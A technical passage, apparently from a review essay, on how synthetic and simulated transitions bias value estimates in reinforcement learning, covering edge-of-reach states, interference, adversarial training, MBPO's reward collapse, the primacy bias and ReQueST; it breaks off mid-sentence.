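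They then repeated the training with the correct values filled in at edge-of-reach states only. This affected 0.4 per cent of states during training and was enough to restore learning. Because the dynamics, rewards and rollout length were unchanged, the result is strong evidence that incorrect values at these states had caused the failure. No practical method could make this correction, because it requires knowing the true values.

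The next test used D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data from simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that an expert gets 100. Sims and colleagues took MOBILE, a leading offline method that penalises the agent where its learned models are uncertain, and replaced those models with the real simulator. The table also includes their own method, RAVL. "Mixed" data come from the replay buffer of an agent in training.

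| Data set | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
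| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

MOBILE's average over the nine data sets falls from 96.7 to 38.5. The swap also turns off the penalty, because a perfect model has no uncertainty, so the drop does not show that accurate predictions are harmful in themselves. Sims and colleagues conclude that such penalties had been controlling the values of edge-of-reach states by accident. Uncertainty tends to be higher far from the recorded data, where rollouts are also likely to end. In three data sets, they found correlations of 0.27 to 0.49 between the penalty of MOPO, an earlier method of this kind, and the disagreement among RAVL's value estimates. These correlations are consistent with their explanation, but the penalties could also have other effects.

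They also checked whether the agent was exploiting errors in the learned model. Without a penalty, value estimates rose beyond 10 billion. At γ = 0.99, rewards would have to be around 100 million per step to justify such values. The rewards the agent collected in the model averaged between 2 and 5, about the same as in the real simulator, so false rewards cannot explain the increase.

The damage varied greatly between robots, and HalfCheetah was barely affected on two of its three data sets. Rollout length may be one reason. RAVL's tuned settings used five-step rollouts for HalfCheetah but one-step rollouts for the Hopper and Walker2d data in the table. In a one-step rollout, any state outside the starting data is reached at the last step. If the MOBILE runs used similar lengths, Hopper and Walker2d were much more exposed to the problem.

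### RAVL

*Reach-Aware Value Learning* (RAVL) drops the penalty on model uncertainty and makes the value estimates themselves cautious. It trains N value networks from different random starting weights and gives them all the target

r + γ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the action the policy chooses in s′ and the minimum is over the N networks. States that appear often as starting points in the training data pull the networks towards similar estimates. At an edge-of-reach state nothing does so, and the networks disagree. Taking the lowest estimate therefore has little effect on well-trained states and a large effect at the edge. An additional term in the training objective keeps the networks diverse.

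If ten networks give C values between −1 and 5, B's target uses the lowest and is 0.9 × (−1), or −0.9. This stops the agent from acting on the false value of 5. But C's true value is 1, so the agent undervalues the way to the goal. Disagreement among the networks can show that a value is untrained, but it doesn't provide the correct value.

In the simple environment, RAVL did about as well as filling in the correct values. On the nine D4RL data sets above, it averaged 96.0 with the true model and 93.8 with learned ones. When Sims and colleagues switched to the true model, they retuned how strongly the method keeps its networks apart. MOBILE's corresponding setting, the weight of its penalty, has no effect with the true model because the penalty is zero. Using learned models on the nine data sets plus three of random behaviour, RAVL averaged 77.3 and MOBILE 80.0. Enlarging the ensemble from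 2 value networks to 100 added only about 1 per cent to the running time.

Sims and colleagues note that models for the main D4RL tasks are already very accurate, so edge-of-reach states are the biggest problem there. Where the model also makes serious errors, an agent may need to be cautious about both those errors and edge-of-reach states, and how to balance the two remains open. In their experiments with camera images, they kept an uncertainty penalty because it helped. RAVL averaged 37.6 in these experiments, against 35.5 for the method it was built on, a small gain given how much the scores varied between runs.

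These results also suggest that the Hallucinated Value Hypothesis, as worded, is too broad. RAVL constantly updates the values of real states towards those of simulated ones, and it learns well. Both studies found that the harm came from bootstrapping from a value that training does not correct. That value belonged to an impossible state in BorderWorld, but it can belong to a realistic one in a short rollout.

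### Longer rollouts

*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes a trade-off in rollout length. Short rollouts require many updates that bootstrap from the last state, and the biases of these updates accumulate. Longer rollouts reduce the number of such updates but accumulate more of the model's prediction errors.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, extended the analysis by Sims and colleagues to long rollouts. After H simulated steps, the first state's value rests on

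r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H V(s_H)

In a rollout of H steps, the final value V(s_H), which may be untrained, has a weight of γ^H in the first state's target. At γ = 0.99, this weight is 95 per cent for 5 steps, 53 per cent for 64 and 0.6 per cent for 512. The rest of the target comes from predicted rewards, which are usually more reliable than an untrained value. Discounting reduces the error most for states near the start of the rollout, and a state just before the end still takes on almost all of it.

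NEUBAY, the method Ni and colleagues developed, has no fixed rollout length and no uncertainty penalty. It trains 100 models and stops a rollout when their disagreement exceeds a threshold taken from the real data. With the most permissive threshold, the largest disagreement found in those data, NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on the 12 D4RL locomotion data sets, and rollouts often lasted hundreds of steps. Lowering the threshold to the 99th percentile of disagreement shortened the rollouts, and the average fell to 45.1. At the 90th percentile it was 22.5. The agents with short rollouts greatly overestimated their values, as the edge-of-reach account predicts. The stricter thresholds kept the agents closer to states the models predicted well, so worse predictions probably don't explain the decline.

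Long rollouts require a stable model. Without layer normalisation, which limits how far each prediction can move the state, NEUBAY's predicted states began to diverge after about ten steps. NEUBAY was also weaker on data that cover only a narrow range of behaviour, where it was among the best on just 3 of 15 data sets. On Hopper medium, adding an uncertainty penalty raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8. On a set of maze tasks, it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best model-based competitor, and adding penalties made its results worse.

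*MAC-v2* (Park and Levine, 2026) applied long rollouts to agents that learn from camera images, where earlier offline methods had typically simulated only five steps. Its model predicts the result of several actions at once, so a rollout of more than 100 environment steps needs far fewer predictions and errors have fewer chances to accumulate. Training updates the value of every state in the rollout except the last, whose value still enters every target. The weight of that final value is smaller for states further from the end of the rollout. At γ = 0.99, it is about 37 per cent for a state 100 steps before the end.

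On five groups of manipulation and puzzle tasks, MAC-v2 succeeded in 46 to 95 per cent of attempts. Two earlier image-based methods with five-step rollouts, LOMPO and OfflineDV2, never exceeded 4 per cent. The methods also differ in how they process images and choose actions, so rollout length explains only part of the gap. On two control tasks from another benchmark, OfflineDV2 averaged 44 points and MAC-v2 averaged 31, although OfflineDV2's scores varied widely between runs.

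## How a label on one state changes the estimates of similar states

A synthetic state can also distort the estimates of real states that never bootstrap from it. A neural network uses the same weights to estimate all states, so an update for one state changes the estimates for others, even if the update's target is a fixed number such as an assigned terminal reward. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) calls this *interference*.

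Interference is often useful. *Learning sparse representations in reinforcement learning* (2019) explains that it can make learning much more powerful by extending each experience to similar states. But it also extends synthetic experiences with extreme labels to similar states.

### An outlier on a straight line

Suppose a single number x describes each state. The real states are at x = 0, 1 and 2, and each has a true value of 1. The agent estimates values with a straight line, V(x) = a + bx, fitted by least squares. With only the real states in the data, the line is flat at 1 and every estimate is correct.

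A designer now adds a synthetic state at x = 4 with a target of −10, perhaps because an invented step from there ends the episode with that reward. The best-fitting line becomes V(x) = 3.20 − 2.83x.

| State | Target | Estimate with one example of each state | Estimate with 100 examples of each real state |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 (real) | 1 | 3.20 | 1.12 |
| x = 1 (real) | 1 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| x = 2 (real) | 1 | −2.46 | 0.81 |
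| x = 4 (synthetic) | −10 | −8.11 | 0.49 |

The line has to tilt to get close to −10, which makes its estimate too low for the nearest real state and too high for the farthest. An agent choosing between x = 0 and x = 2 should be indifferent, but it now strongly prefers x = 0. More real data reduces the distortion, but the line then barely reflects the penalty at x = 4.

The distortion grows in proportion to the label. With one example of each state, every extra point of penalty lowers the estimate at x = 2 by 0.31 and raises the estimate at x = 0 by 0.2. A label of −100 would put these estimates at about −31 and 21. A designer who picks a very large penalty to be safe therefore also increases the errors at real states.

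In practice, an agent approaches the best fit through many small updates. Each update changes the weights by αδ∇V(s), where α is the step size, δ is the target minus the current estimate, and ∇V(s) lists how much the estimate at s changes with each weight. For a linear function, the estimate at another state z changes by αδ times the dot product of ∇V(s) and ∇V(z). For an update at x = 4 on the line, this product is 1 + 4z, or 1, 5 and 9 at the three real states. If α = 0.01, the first update from the flat line has δ = −11 and lowers their estimates by 0.11, 0.55 and 0.99. The overestimate at x = 0 appears later, as updates for the real states raise the line again.

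### When a flexible network can absorb the outlier

A more flexible function can avoid the tilt. If the line had one extra weight that affected only x = 4, training could set that weight to −11 and leave the estimates for the real states at 1. A table has a separate weight for every state. Tile coding approximates this by dividing the state space into overlapping regions, each with its own weight.

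Fitting the training states perfectly does not determine the estimates at other states. The cubic curve 1 − (11/24)x(x − 1)(x − 2) passes through all four points, but it gives −1.75 at x = 3 and 3.75 at x = −1. If those are real states that the agent has not visited yet, the synthetic label distorts its estimates of both.

It is harder to change one state's estimate without changing others when the network has too little capacity. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that improving one state's estimate may worsen others, especially when there are more states than learnable parameters. Extra capacity helps less if the network represents a synthetic state almost exactly as it represents a real one. For example, a synthetic image of a car leaving the road may share nearly all its features with images of ordinary driving. *Measuring and Mitigating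 Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies the danger as generalising across states like these, which call for very different behaviour.

Trained value networks may behave more like a lookup table than a straight line. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that networks trained with temporal-difference methods updated their estimates much like a lookup table, with weak interference, meaning that an update for one state had little effect on others. In networks trained with policy-gradient losses, which adjust the policy directly, an update for one state had a larger effect on the policy in other states. An outlier may therefore do less harm in a DQN agent than it would with a straight line. The drawback is poor generalisation, and *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* points out that a network with no interference could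 not generalise.

### Conflicting targets at familiar states

Aminmansour and colleagues note that the effect of a synthetic label also depends on whether its state falls outside or inside the range of states the agent has observed. Outside that range, a network with enough capacity can fit the new target locally, without changing its estimates for observed states. Inside it, a target that roughly agrees with the current estimates has little effect. They consider a very different target inside the range the most problematic case, because it can skew estimates that real experience had already made accurate.

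If the label of −10 is moved from x = 4 to x = 2, the data contain two targets for the same state, 1 and −10. The straight line then gives 2, −1 and −4 for the three real states. A fully flexible function gets x = 0 and x = 1 right, but its best estimate at x = 2 is −4.5, the average of the two targets. More capacity can't fix this, because the network can return only one value for each input. The invented failures for stepping right from B in the corridor created the same kind of conflict.

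Aminmansour and colleagues use the distinction to compare the four variants of Dyna. The targets of multi-step predecessor updates should mostly agree with the existing estimates, while those of multi-step successor updates are likely to conflict with them. The one-step variants should do slightly better than the multi-step successor variant.

This is a prediction that their experiments do not test separately. Their BorderWorld agents stored values in a table, so bootstrapping alone caused those failures. On the three standard tasks, the values were a linear function of 200 features from a network with frozen weights, so the agent could not learn new features to isolate an outlier. Bootstrapping and interference could both have done harm on those tasks.

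### Rewards predicted for unlabelled states

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, measured what a network predicts for states whose reward the agent never observes. A simulated robot waters plants in a 10-by-10 room. The reward is 1 for watering a dry plant, -1 for watering a wet one and -0.2 for spilling water on the floor, but the robot observes these rewards only in the left half of the room. A network called the reward model learns from the left half and predicts rewards for the whole room, and the agent trains its action values on these predictions.

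When both halves had the same kind of plant, the agent learned to water properly on both sides. To measure how well the predictions carry over, Mohammedalamen and Bowling divide the reward model's mean squared error where rewards are unobserved by its error where they are observed. The ratio was 1.004. A table could not have carried the predictions over, because rewards observed on the left would not change its estimates for the right.

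They then added cacti to the right half, with a penalty of 1 for watering one. The agent never saw this penalty and watered the cacti about as often as the plants. The ratio rose above 2 billion, but its size means little because the error on observed rewards was almost zero. The error on cacti, which stayed high throughout training, is more informative.

The agent's input encodes a plant as (1, 1, 0) and a cactus as (0, 1, 1), so it distinguishes the two, but they share the middle number. A linear reward model shows how this overlap can lead to the mistake. If the model learns only that watering a plant earns a reward of 1, the smallest weights that fit are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which predict a reward of 0.5 for watering a cactus.

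In the next experiment, the left half contained both plants and cacti, and the right half also had five new kinds of plant. The linear model must now predict 1 for (1, 1, 0) and −1 for (0, 1, 1), and the smallest weights that do so are 1, 0 and −1. The penalty on (0, 1, 1) raises the prediction for the unlabelled new plant (1, 0, 0) from 0.5 to 1, the same effect as at x = 0 on the line.

The real agent, whose reward model was a convolutional network, behaved much as this calculation suggests. It watered (1, 0, 0) about 4.0 times per episode, compared with 3.3 times for ordinary plants in the left half, though the 95 per cent interval for (1, 0, 0) ran from 0.8 to 8.0. It never watered (0, 0, 1), for which the linear model predicts −1, and hardly ever watered the other three, for which the prediction is 0.

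Mohammedalamen and Bowling also trained 500 reward models from different starting weights and had the agent rely on the more pessimistic predictions. Averaging all ten models in each sample reduced watering of (1, 0, 0) to 1.23 times per episode. Using only the five most pessimistic reduced it to 0.82, and using only the most pessimistic one reduced it to 0.75. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining models, and only a little from pessimism.

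They also tried replacing every unobserved reward with 0, which in effect labels real states. With ordinary plants in both halves, the agent trained this way watered only the plants on the left and often spilled water on the floor. Interference may not be the cause of the spills, since a label of 0 hides the penalty for spilling in the right half.

### Action values after adversarial training

Adversarial training uses synthetic inputs without giving them a reward. For each real observation s, it considers all observations within a small distance ε and penalises the network according to

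max [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)]

Here a* is the action the network ranks first in s, and the maximum is over the altered observations ŝ and all other actions a. The penalty encourages the network to keep ranking a* first when the observation is altered, whether or not its value estimates are correct.

Korkmaz (2021), in *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*, tested agents' value estimates for lower-ranked actions in Atari games. She forced agents to take their second-ranked action in a random share of states, which should reduce performance only slightly if that action is nearly as good as the first. Performance fell less for agents trained with double DQN, a standard variant of DQN, than for agents trained with an adversarial version of it. The results were averages over only ten episodes, and the comparison is indirect because the two kinds of agent may visit different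 states, where taking the second-ranked action does more or less harm.

In a follow-up, *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2026) also forced agents to take the action they ranked last. In the table, 0 means no loss and 1 means the score fell to the game's minimum. Each figure is the loss averaged over all shares of forced actions, from 0% to 100%.

| Game | Ordinary agent, second-ranked action | Ordinary agent, last-ranked action | Adversarially trained agent, second-ranked action | Adversarially trained agent, last-ranked action |
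|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.191 | 0.398 | 0.449 | 0.311 |
| RoadRunner | 0.247 | 0.393 | 0.414 | 0.345 |
| Freeway | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.351 | 0.241 |

For the adversarially trained agents, taking the last-ranked action hurt performance less than taking the second-ranked one in all three games. A difference in the states visited would not easily explain this reversal within the same agent. Korkmaz interprets it as a sign that these agents assign random values to the actions they do not choose. But random values should make the two losses about equal, so the reversal looks more systematic than that. She also found that the adversarially trained agents gave their preferred actions higher values than ordinary agents did, although both scored about the same. In 2021 she had only suggested that such overestimation might occur.

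Her proof that adversarial training can have these effects relies on shared weights. It uses an environment with two states and three actions, where each action has one set of weights for both states. For example, the actions' true values could be 1, 0.19 and 0.2 in state 1, and 0.19, 1 and 0.2 in state 2. Action 2 is then the worst action in state 1 and the best in state 2.

Increasing the weights of actions 1 and 2 by 5 per cent and reducing those of action 3 by 5 per cent widens the best action's lead in both states. But raising action 2's value in state 2 also raises it in state 1, where the estimates become 1.05, 0.1995 and 0.19. The best action's estimate is now too high, and the other two actions have swapped ranks. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the total penalty falls by about 0.087 while the average squared prediction error rises from 0 to only about 0.001, so training moves the estimates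 towards these wrong values.

The result depends on the form of the penalty, which keeps falling as the best action's lead widens. In this example, it does so even at the correct values, where no alteration of size 0.1 could change the best action. If the penalty stopped at zero, the correct values would remain the best solution.

Korkmaz found the same pattern with a more recent adversarial method, Optimal Robust Policy. *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* adds results for a third method, RADIAL, but reports the last-ranked action for only one game. The supplement also describes a 2024 proof by Li and colleagues that an optimal robust policy exists under their assumptions. Korkmaz's proof is compatible with theirs because it shows only that the conflict arises in some environments.

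No one appears to have independently replicated the Atari results. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a 2023 study in which certified adversarial training limited generalisation, but that study is also Korkmaz's. In takeover tests by Lan and colleagues, adversarially trained walking robots did slightly worse than ordinary ones. This provides some outside support, but the tests did not measure the values of actions the robots had not chosen.

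## What the bias does early in training

Early in training, a critic's estimates come mostly from its network's random initial weights, and the agent has little real experience to correct them. If the agent also learns from a simulator that is still being trained, the simulator's predictions are poor too, because they are based on the same few transitions.

Synthetic transitions can still make up most of the training data at this stage. Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), a widely used descendant of Dyna, adds simulated transitions to a SAC agent's training data. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) ran a version that, for every real step, simulates 400 transitions and makes 20 updates. Each update uses a batch of 256 transitions, only about 13 of them real.

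With so many updates, a faulty prediction can distort an action's estimated value before the agent has tested the prediction. Suppose the estimate starts at 0, the simulator always gives it a target of −10, and each update closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap. After 44 updates, the estimate is −9.9. MBPO makes that many updates in three real steps, although a given action won't appear in every batch.

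### How long a correction takes

Now suppose the action is truly worth 1, its estimate is −10, and the alternative is worth 0. Each real trial has the correct target of 1 and again moves the estimate 10 per cent of the way. After n trials the estimate is

1 − 11 × 0.9ⁿ

which first rises above 0 at the 23rd trial. An agent that always picks the action with the higher estimate never makes even the first trial. If random exploration picks the action 5 per cent of the time, 23 trials take about 460 passes through the decision.

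| Starting estimate | Real trials needed | Passes if the agent tries the action 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7 | 140 |
| −10 | 23 | 460 |
| −100 | 44 | 880 |

The size of the error matters less than how often the agent explores. Going from −10 to −100 roughly doubles the number of passes, but cutting exploration from 5 to 0.5 per cent multiplies it by ten. Developers often reduce exploration as training goes on, which slows the correction of any remaining low estimates.

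An overestimate of the same size disappears much faster. If an action is worth −1 and its estimate starts at 10, the estimate also takes 23 trials to fall below 0. But the agent prefers that action and picks it 95 per cent of the time, so the correction takes about 24 passes. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil describe the same asymmetry in critics. An agent that seeks reward tends to visit states it overvalues and avoid those it undervalues, which leaves the low estimates uncorrected.

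The same invented failure does less damage later in training. Once the estimate has reached 1, a single update towards −10 lowers it to −0.1, and one real trial brings it back above 0. This recovery takes about 20 passes instead of 460, which is one reason to phase a penalty in gradually.

These numbers apply only if the simulator has stopped producing the false target. If the simulator keeps producing it and supplies 95 per cent of the updates for this action, the estimate settles at 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (−10) = −9.45, however long training lasts. An early bias therefore disappears only if its source stops and the agent keeps trying the action. An agent that learns from a fixed data set cannot keep trying it.

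### A simulator whose rewards collapsed

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil compared MBPO with plain SAC on six tasks from OpenAI Gym and fifteen from the DeepMind Control Suite, with six random seeds per task. Both collections simulate robots with the same physics engine. MBPO learned faster than SAC on the Gym tasks. On several DeepMind tasks, it never did better than a random policy, although SAC learned them. The researchers counted six such tasks in their first paper and seven of the fifteen in their follow-up. ALM, another Dyna-style algorithm, also failed on the six. The researchers tried 174 combinations of settings on two of the failing tasks, and none worked consistently.

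The critic's estimates were often near zero or far too low, though on two tasks with a four-legged robot they were too high. To find out how much of this error came from the model, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil replaced the model with the true simulator on six tasks. The extreme underestimates became much milder, and the agent could learn where it had previously failed. But on four of the six tasks it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC, so model errors can't be the only problem.

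Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), traced the low estimates to how MBPO trains its model. The networks predict both the reward and the change in the robot's state, and training minimises one combined error. If the state values are on a much larger scale than the reward, errors in the state dominate and the model hardly learns the reward.

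They tested this on humanoid-stand, in which a simulated human body has to stand up. They trained three SAC agents and gradually fed MBPO's model the stored transitions of the agent with the most consistently high returns. The rewards in these data were well above zero, but the model's predicted rewards clustered near zero. Their plot shows one seed, and they observed the same underestimation in several others.

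Since these data came from a successful agent, avoidance cannot have caused the collapse. The model failed to learn rewards that were in its training data, so more good experience would probably not have helped.

The bias can greatly lower the critic's value estimates. If an agent earns a reward of 0.8 at every step and γ is 0.99, the correct value is 80. If 95 per cent of transitions wrongly carry a reward of 0, the average reward is 0.04 and the value estimate settles near 4. Shrinking every reward equally would not change which action looks best, but it would shrink the differences between good and bad actions, so the model's other errors could more easily outweigh them. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil argue that the low estimates also upset SAC's balance between exploration and exploitation, which makes the agent's real experience less varied and holds the policy back further. The avoidance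 loop may therefore have prolonged the failure, although it didn't start it.

Their repair, Fixing That Free Lunch (FTFL), makes two changes:

- It rescales the next-state and reward targets separately, so that both count in the model's training.
- It predicts the next state itself instead of the change from the current one. On humanoid-stand, predicting the change had made the model's predictions much more uncertain.

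Either change alone left returns low on the seven failing tasks, in tests with three seeds per setting. With both changes, the agent beat SAC on five of the seven, three with the humanoid and two with the four-legged robot, in tests with six seeds per task. FTFL also kept MBPO's strong results on the six Gym tasks.

The two remaining tasks use a one-legged hopping robot with a sensor that detects contact with the ground. The sensor's readings jump abruptly, and the model fits them poorly. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil removed the sensor, FTFL matched SAC on the standing task but not on the hopping task.

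They also tested two MBPO variants, M2AC and MACURA, that discard simulated transitions when the model is too uncertain. Both failed on humanoid-stand without the repair and learned with it. These filters rely on disagreement among several networks, but networks trained with the same flawed objective can agree on a wrong reward. M2AC also subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the predicted rewards, which cannot help when those predictions are already too low. They tested the variants on only this task and did not tune either one exhaustively.

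### The primacy bias

Training too much on its first real experiences can also harm an agent. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer et al., 2022) defines primacy bias as an agent's tendency to overfit early data in a way that impairs later learning. In the paper's most extreme test, a SAC agent collected 100 transitions with a four-legged robot, made 100,000 updates on them and then trained normally. It still had not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

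A further experiment tested whether poor data were to blame. An agent that made nine updates per step performed badly on the same task. A fresh agent with the same settings, trained on the first agent's stored transitions, quickly approached the best possible performance on average over ten runs. The data were good enough, but the first agent could not learn from them. In the avoidance loop, by contrast, the agent lacks the data it needs.

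This suggested resetting part or all of the agent's networks from time to time while keeping the stored data. Across the DeepMind tasks, resets raised SAC's average score, excluding the best and worst quarters of runs, from 501 to 656. The 95 per cent intervals, 389 to 609 and 549 to 753, overlap. Resets made little difference on the running task cheetah-run, where the ordinary agent already succeeded.

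Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the priming test on a simpler task and explained the result differently. Their agents collected 1,000 random transitions and made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them, with five seeds each. More priming delayed learning but did not prevent it. The critic's estimates had grown enormous even for transitions it had trained on. Overfitting would not explain this, since an overfitted critic should be accurate on the data it has memorised.

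Hussing and colleagues suspect that the growth in value estimates starts with actions the agent has never tried. As in offline learning, the targets can include the values of such actions, so a hallucinated value can enter the targets even when every state in training is real. They propose that the optimiser's momentum, which carries the direction of past updates into new ones, then drives the estimates higher. When they kept the policy close to the recorded actions, the estimates grew much less. Scaling the critic's last layer of features to a fixed length prevented the growth altogether, and the agent started learning as soon as priming ended.

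Synthetic data can protect the agent from the primacy bias. Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023), in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, trained MBPO on a hopping robot from Gym, with five runs per setting. Resetting the agent made it perform worse. Increasing the number of agent updates per real step improved performance until there were 80, whereas plain SAC already performed worse at 20. But updating the environment model five or ten times as often as usual clearly reduced performance.

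They explain that the agent has so many slightly noisy simulated transitions that it cannot easily memorise them, but the model learns from a small set of real transitions and can overfit those. In their tests with frequent model updates, resetting the model instead of the agent improved results on three of four robots.

This pattern did not hold on the DeepMind tasks where MBPO failed. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found that resetting the model on these tasks changed nothing, but resetting the agent let it learn both four-legged tasks and make some progress on one humanoid task. Resetting the model probably didn't help because the reward collapse would recur in a fresh model trained with the same unbalanced error. SAC with the same resets still did better than MBPO on most tasks.

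### Visits that do not correct an estimate

The calculation of 23 trials assumed that every real trial has the right target. This is true if the action ends the episode and the agent observes the final reward. Otherwise the target includes an estimate of the next state's value, and that estimate may also be wrong.

*DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) uses *corrective feedback* to mean that an agent picks an overrated action, observes its real value and lowers its estimate. The paper shows that agents that bootstrap may lack this feedback. Visiting a state can even increase the error there, if the update moves an accurate estimate towards a wrong target.

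Their example is a tree in which the agent goes left or right at each branching point until it reaches one of four end states and receives a reward. Every episode starts at the root, so the agent updates the root's values each time. But if it picks an unfavoured direction 5 per cent of the time, it reaches an end state that requires two such choices only once in 400 episodes. The states whose values are most often wrong are therefore the ones it visits least. If a table stored each state's values separately, they would eventually become correct. But in the example, states share weights, so an update based on a wrong target can also spoil estimates that were already right.

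Kumar and colleagues also prove that, in some environments of depth H, the number of updates Q-learning needs grows at least in proportion to γ^(−H). This holds even if every transition is available and the network's features can represent the correct values almost perfectly. For H = 100, γ^(−H) is about 38,000 at γ = 0.9 but only 2.7 at γ = 0.99, so at common discount factors the bound is weak unless the task is very deep.

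Their remedy, DisCor, trains a second network to estimate Δ, the error that has accumulated in each value. It then weights each transition in proportion to

exp(−γΔ(s′, a′)/τ)

where a′ is the action the agent would choose in s′, and τ controls how strongly the weights differ. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 5, a transition whose next value has an estimated error of 10 gets about a sixth of the weight of one whose next value has no error. The agent thus learns first from targets that are likely to be right, such as those at the ends of the tree, and the corrections spread backward from there.

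DisCor's success rate was 50 per cent higher than SAC's on ten robot-arm tasks learned together. After 500,000 steps, DisCor had made progress on seven of the tasks, compared with three for SAC. The gain was small on standard Gym tasks, where SAC already did well.

DisCor reweights real transitions, and it may be less reliable for synthetic ones because it learns its error estimate, Δ, by bootstrapping too. If no training transition starts from a given state, no update corrects Δ there, so Δ may be as arbitrary as the value estimate whose error it is meant to measure.

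*Generating Critic-Guided Synthetic Experience in Latent World Models* (2026), which presents a method for learning from fixed data, reports that bootstrapping from imagined next states can degrade performance. The method therefore trains the critic on recorded data alone and uses synthetic transitions only to improve the policy.

### Whether the harm is mainly early

The theoretical analysis in *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lai, Shen and colleagues, 2021) suggests gradually increasing the share of real data, so that the agent relies most on simulated data at the start. This is nearly the opposite of holding synthetic data back until the simulator has improved, which would make sense if they did most of their harm early. A version of MBPO with automatically scheduled settings clearly outperformed the original on several control tasks, and its schedule for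 real data agreed with the analysis. The scheduler also adjusted other settings, so the share of real data may account for only part of the gain. Simulated transitions may be worth most when real ones are scarce, even if the simulator is still poor.

Value errors can also appear after learning has gone well for a while. Kumar and colleagues tested this in small environments where they knew the correct values. They gave the agent every possible transition, so lack of exploration could not explain its mistakes. When the agent learned from a replay buffer, its value error rose sharply at several points in training, and its performance sometimes got worse when its policy was already close to the best one. When it learned only from its current policy's distribution of states, the error fell quickly at first and then settled well above zero.

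Hussing and colleagues saw something similar on a humanoid running task with 32 updates per step. In five runs, the estimates diverged at arbitrary times, not just at the start. They conjecture that divergence depends on how well the data cover the possible states and actions, rather than on how much experience the agent has. This would fit the edge-of-reach experiment by Sims and colleagues, where the collapse came only after the policy had improved enough to head for untrained states.

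Early and late harm can also occur in the same training run. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) first trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from data in which some digits were rare, then continued with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The more uneven the first data set, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits. Extra practice on these digits at first increased the share of images the network could classify correctly within a fixed number of attempts, but with prolonged practice that share fell again because the network was forgetting the common digits.

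How long early damage lasts may also depend on network size. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) compares networks trained first on data unlike the target task to networks trained first on the target data. Small networks ended up markedly less accurate if they had started with the unrelated data, even though they no longer did well on that data either. In large enough networks, the order made almost no difference. These experiments did not involve reinforcement learning, where a critic's targets depend on its own estimates instead of fixed labels. A larger critic might therefore recover from bad early data but still keep learning from bad targets.

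## How realistic synthetic states need to be

Designers sometimes make synthetic states unusual on purpose, whereas the faulty predictions in MBPO were accidental. A delivery robot that avoids stairs gathers no data about falling down them, and a simulator that reproduces the robot's usual day will rarely show a fall. To teach the robot about stairs, a designer has to make the simulator produce states that are improbable in the robot's data.

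The further a synthetic state lies from the data, the more can go wrong. The state may be impossible, in which case no label is correct. A person may misread a garbled image and mislabel it. Or the image may contain visible artifacts from the software that made it, and the network may learn to associate the penalty with those artifacts instead of the danger.

It helps to label harmless synthetic states as well as dangerous ones, because a reward model may otherwise learn to penalise flaws in the synthetic images. Suppose a linear reward model has two inputs. The first is 1 if the robot is on stairs and 0 otherwise, and the second measures blur. Ordinary real images are (0, 0) and have a reward of 0. The only images of stairs are synthetic, with a blur of 3 and a label of −10. The smallest weights that fit these data are −1 for stairs and −3 for blur. A sharp, real image of stairs then gets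 a predicted reward of only −1, while an equally blurred image of safe pavement gets −9. Adding one synthetic image of a safe place, with the same blur and a label of 0, changes the weights to −10 and 0, so the model penalises only stairs, as the designer intended.

### ReQueST

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, put the trade-off into a formula. Their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), lets a person judge dangerous behaviour that no agent has carried out. It works as follows:

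1. Developers record trajectories, for example of random actions, and train a generative model on them. The model estimates the probability p(τ) of any trajectory τ from its starting state and each later step.
2. An optimiser searches for a hypothetical trajectory that would be useful to label and is not too improbable.
3. A person labels each transition in it as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. An ensemble of neural networks learns to predict these labels. Each class has a fixed reward, so the predictions also serve as a reward model. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the person is satisfied.
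5. The agent goes to work in the real environment. It uses the learned dynamics to simulate possible action sequences and picks the one with the highest predicted reward.

In step 2, the optimiser maximises

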